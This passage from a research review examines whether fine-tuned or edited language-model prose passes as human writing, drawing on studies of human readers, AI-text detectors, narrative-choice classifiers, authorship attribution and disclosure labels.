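The paper gives the fine-tuned percentages directly, and the prompted ones follow from its odds ratios. These ratios overstate the preferences because they divide the odds of choosing one passage by the odds of choosing the other. The two odds are inverses, so each ratio is the square of the actual preference. For example, the trained writers' odds ratio for style after fine-tuning is 8.16, but they preferred the model's passages by about 2.9 to 1. Similarly, the "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human passages over prompted ones were about 2.5 to 1 and 2.8 to 1.

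Even so, fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference and had a similarly large effect on detection. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author, so Pangram's 3% is a single passage.

The study didn't ask readers to guess whether a person or a model wrote each passage, so it doesn't show that they took the fine-tuned passages for human writing. The competing passages came from writers imitating the author, so the study also doesn't show that a model can replace the original author. The comparison was somewhat unequal too, because the fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had already read.

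A real author had already decided what happens in each passage, and the model only had to put it into words. The results are therefore strong evidence that a fine-tuned model can write convincing literary sentences, but weak evidence that it can decide what a story should contain.

### Drafts that people edited by hand

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied people who tried to put their own style into a model's draft. Each of the 81 participants produced six texts, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote two alone. For each of the other four, they listed the details to include, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it to sound like themselves.

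The researchers compared the texts using LUAR, the style embedding described earlier. They expressed the differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Editing brought a draft closer to the participant's own unaided writing | 0.55 |
| Editing moved a draft away from model text | 0.41 |
| After editing, the text was still closer to model text than to the participant's unaided writing | 1.43 |
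| Edited texts by different people were more alike than their unaided texts | 1.42 |

Each participant's edits moved the model's drafts towards that participant's own writing more than towards other people's. Yet an edited text was still closer to other participants' edited texts than to its editor's unaided writing, so all the edited texts evidently kept much of the model's style.

Participants didn't perceive this gap. They rated their edited texts about as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). They may have missed the remaining traces of the model or not considered them part of their style. If someone doesn't care whether a sentence has a participial clause, an embedding that responds to such clauses will measure their style differently from how they judge it.

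The embedding probably exaggerates the gap between edited and unaided writing, because participants never did the same task both ways. The researchers might compare an edited apology with unaided wedding vows, and some of the difference would come from the task. But the difference in tasks can't easily explain why edited texts by different people were so alike.

Baumler and colleagues also didn't test recipients' reactions, so we can't infer from the participants' opinions what anyone else would think. A widow who knows how her friend usually writes might notice a phrase in a condolence letter that the friend accepted without hesitation.

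### Which readers can tell

Most people are bad at recognising machine prose, but some are very good. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to judge whether articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or a model. Half came from American publications, and models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than chance. The five who often used them were highly accurate, even without training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

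Studies with other readers and kinds of text give much lower accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test of 63 university lecturers on excerpts of German academic writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) had readers judge short posts, some of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemma model had altered. The table shows how often each group was right:

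| Readers and texts | AI text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users of models, articles by GPT-4o | 93% | 96–97% |
| Others, the same articles | 57% | 48% |
| University lecturers, academic excerpts | 57% | 64% |
| Readers of LinkedIn posts | 43% | 67% |

The LinkedIn readers could also answer "don't know", which counts as wrong here. Excluding those answers, they were right 56.5% of the time overall. One prompt told the models not to sound like AI, but this didn't make the posts harder to recognise. Readers identified 53% of the posts Claude altered under this prompt, which tied for Claude's highest rate.

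Experience with AI may be less help in recognising AI text when a person has supplied the content. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) found no clear link between how much readers used AI and how well they recognised AI translations of novels. A translation keeps the original author's characters, plot and images, which leaves only the wording as a clue. Besides wording, the frequent users in the 2025 study looked for formulaic structure, vague optimistic endings and a lack of originality.

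That study used models from 2024, and its averages don't show how much the experts differed. One of the five caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model, and none after a further attempt to make o1-pro's articles sound human. That expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. The other four caught at least 87% of both sets of o1-pro articles. A panel is therefore a more dependable test than a single experienced reader.

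No published study appears to have asked readers whether a person wrote direction-edited text. Readers in Diallo and colleagues' experiment rated emotion and comprehensibility, and those in the A3S study chose the closer of two imitations.

Such a study should compare edited and human texts of equal fluency. If editing damages the prose, readers as well as detectors could mistake it for human writing, because the experts knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

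### Hidden ability or missing choices

These results may mean that models can already write more like people, but post-training hides this ability. Base models use many grammatical features at close to human rates. Fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's prose quickly, at a median cost of $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words. Imitations were no better for authors with larger bodies of work, though more text should help if the model were learning to write literary prose from nothing.

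However, even the smallest of those bodies of work was large. At the paper's price of $25 per million tokens, the costs imply roughly 1 to 11 million training tokens per author, which is far more information about a writer than a single direction computed from a few dozen texts can hold. The fine-tuning results show what GPT-4o can learn to do, but they don't show that it already had an ability that an edit could bring out.

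The other interpretation is that removing an AI-like habit makes the text plainer without adding the choices a person would have made. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed evidence for this in *StoryScope*. They had a model infer a premise from each of 10,272 published short stories, and five other models wrote new stories from those premises. A language model then recorded 304 features of every story. The researchers set aside the stylistic features, which left 257 that described narrative choices, such as whether the plot has flashbacks or who brings about the ending.

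A classifier that used only these choices separated human stories from AI ones with a macro-F1 of 93.2% (an average over the two groups that is lowered by both misses and false alarms). Narrators explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. Subplots were absent from 79% of AI stories and 57% of human ones.

Removing familiar signs of AI prose made little difference to the classifier's score. When Gemini rewrote clichés, purple prose and similar faults in 278 of its own stories but left the plots unchanged, the score fell from 95.5% to 93.9%.

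This is good evidence about rewriting, but it applies less directly to editing the residual stream, because a rewrite starts from a finished story, whereas an edit in the middle layers acts while the model is still generating the story and can affect what happens next. In Diallo and colleagues' experiment, an anger vector changed the events in a family's life as well as the tone. A direction could in principle also make plots less tidy, though nobody seems to have tested this with narrative features.

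The human stories also varied more, lying on average 22% further from their group's centre than a typical model's stories lay from that model's centre. We should expect part of this difference, because thousands of stories by many authors should vary more than thousands by one model. But this is the right comparison if one model writes for many people.

A fixed style edit may not add much variety. Activation addition shifts every state at the edited layer by the same vector, so the differences between texts at that layer stay the same. Full ablation can only shrink those differences or leave them unchanged. Any increase in variety has to come from the later layers or from the different words the model then writes. Anand and colleagues think their edited texts vary more in style, but they base this on reading samples. Measuring the spread of edited, unedited and human texts on the same prompts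 would settle the question.

The two interpretations are compatible. Post-training may hide a wider range of sentence styles, but recovering those styles would not supply a person's choice of subject, order and emphasis. That would explain why fine-tuned GPT-4o did well when a real author had determined the content, and why models did badly on narrative choices when they had only a premise. But post-training may also have narrowed the range of plots that models write. *StoryScope* used chat models, so it doesn't show whether base models would make the same narrative choices.

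### Detection, attribution and disclosure

Recent models can judge prose and ideas separately. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. When judging the prose of about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents.

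In one test, people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of the stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. An edit that changes only wording might therefore get text past a prose detector but not past a judge that is good at recognising AI-generated ideas. These accuracy figures may not hold for models with edited residual streams, since ablation alone greatly lowered Pangram's detection rate for several models.

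Detection rates also depend on what counts as AI writing. Some benchmarks in that study label any human text that a model has processed as AI writing, even though the lightest edits in one of them changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the changes are more extensive, so the same lightly edited letter can count as a miss for one detector and a correct result for another.

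Attribution has a related problem, because a recognisable style may point to the model it came from rather than the one that wrote the text. Three of the models that Desai and colleagues tested named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. For eight other developers, the best model was right only 35% of the time. The same three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that Moonshot trained models on Claude's output.

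Models can also identify individual writers. Without writing samples, web access or a list of candidates, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. On public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. Paraphrasing a text with a model only partly protected the writer's identity, because the content still contained clues.

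These texts were genuine, so the results don't show how often a model would attribute a good imitation to the person imitated. If imitation improves, a confident attribution could become evidence only that a text resembles someone's writing, not that they wrote it.

Readers can't reliably detect AI use that a writer hasn't disclosed. Readers in the LinkedIn study labelled human posts as human three times as often as they labelled them AI, but they split evenly on the AI-altered posts. The inexperienced readers in the 2025 study flagged about half of the human articles as AI, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. These errors can mislead readers or lead to false accusations against writers.

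It is unknown whether readers' preferences would change if they were told which text was AI-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran only blind comparisons, though they discuss making it legal to train on copyrighted books only if the AI output is prominently labeled. They add that people might buy a cheaper book even if they knew AI had written it.

A simple "AI" or "human" label would also describe many texts poorly. The participants who edited a model's draft of their wedding vows chose the details, changed the wording and felt that the result sounded like them. Baumler and colleagues warn that hiding the model's part, either by not disclosing it or by removing its stylistic traces, makes it harder for readers to know who they are dealing with. A more informative label would show whether the model supplied the ideas, the first draft or only corrections.
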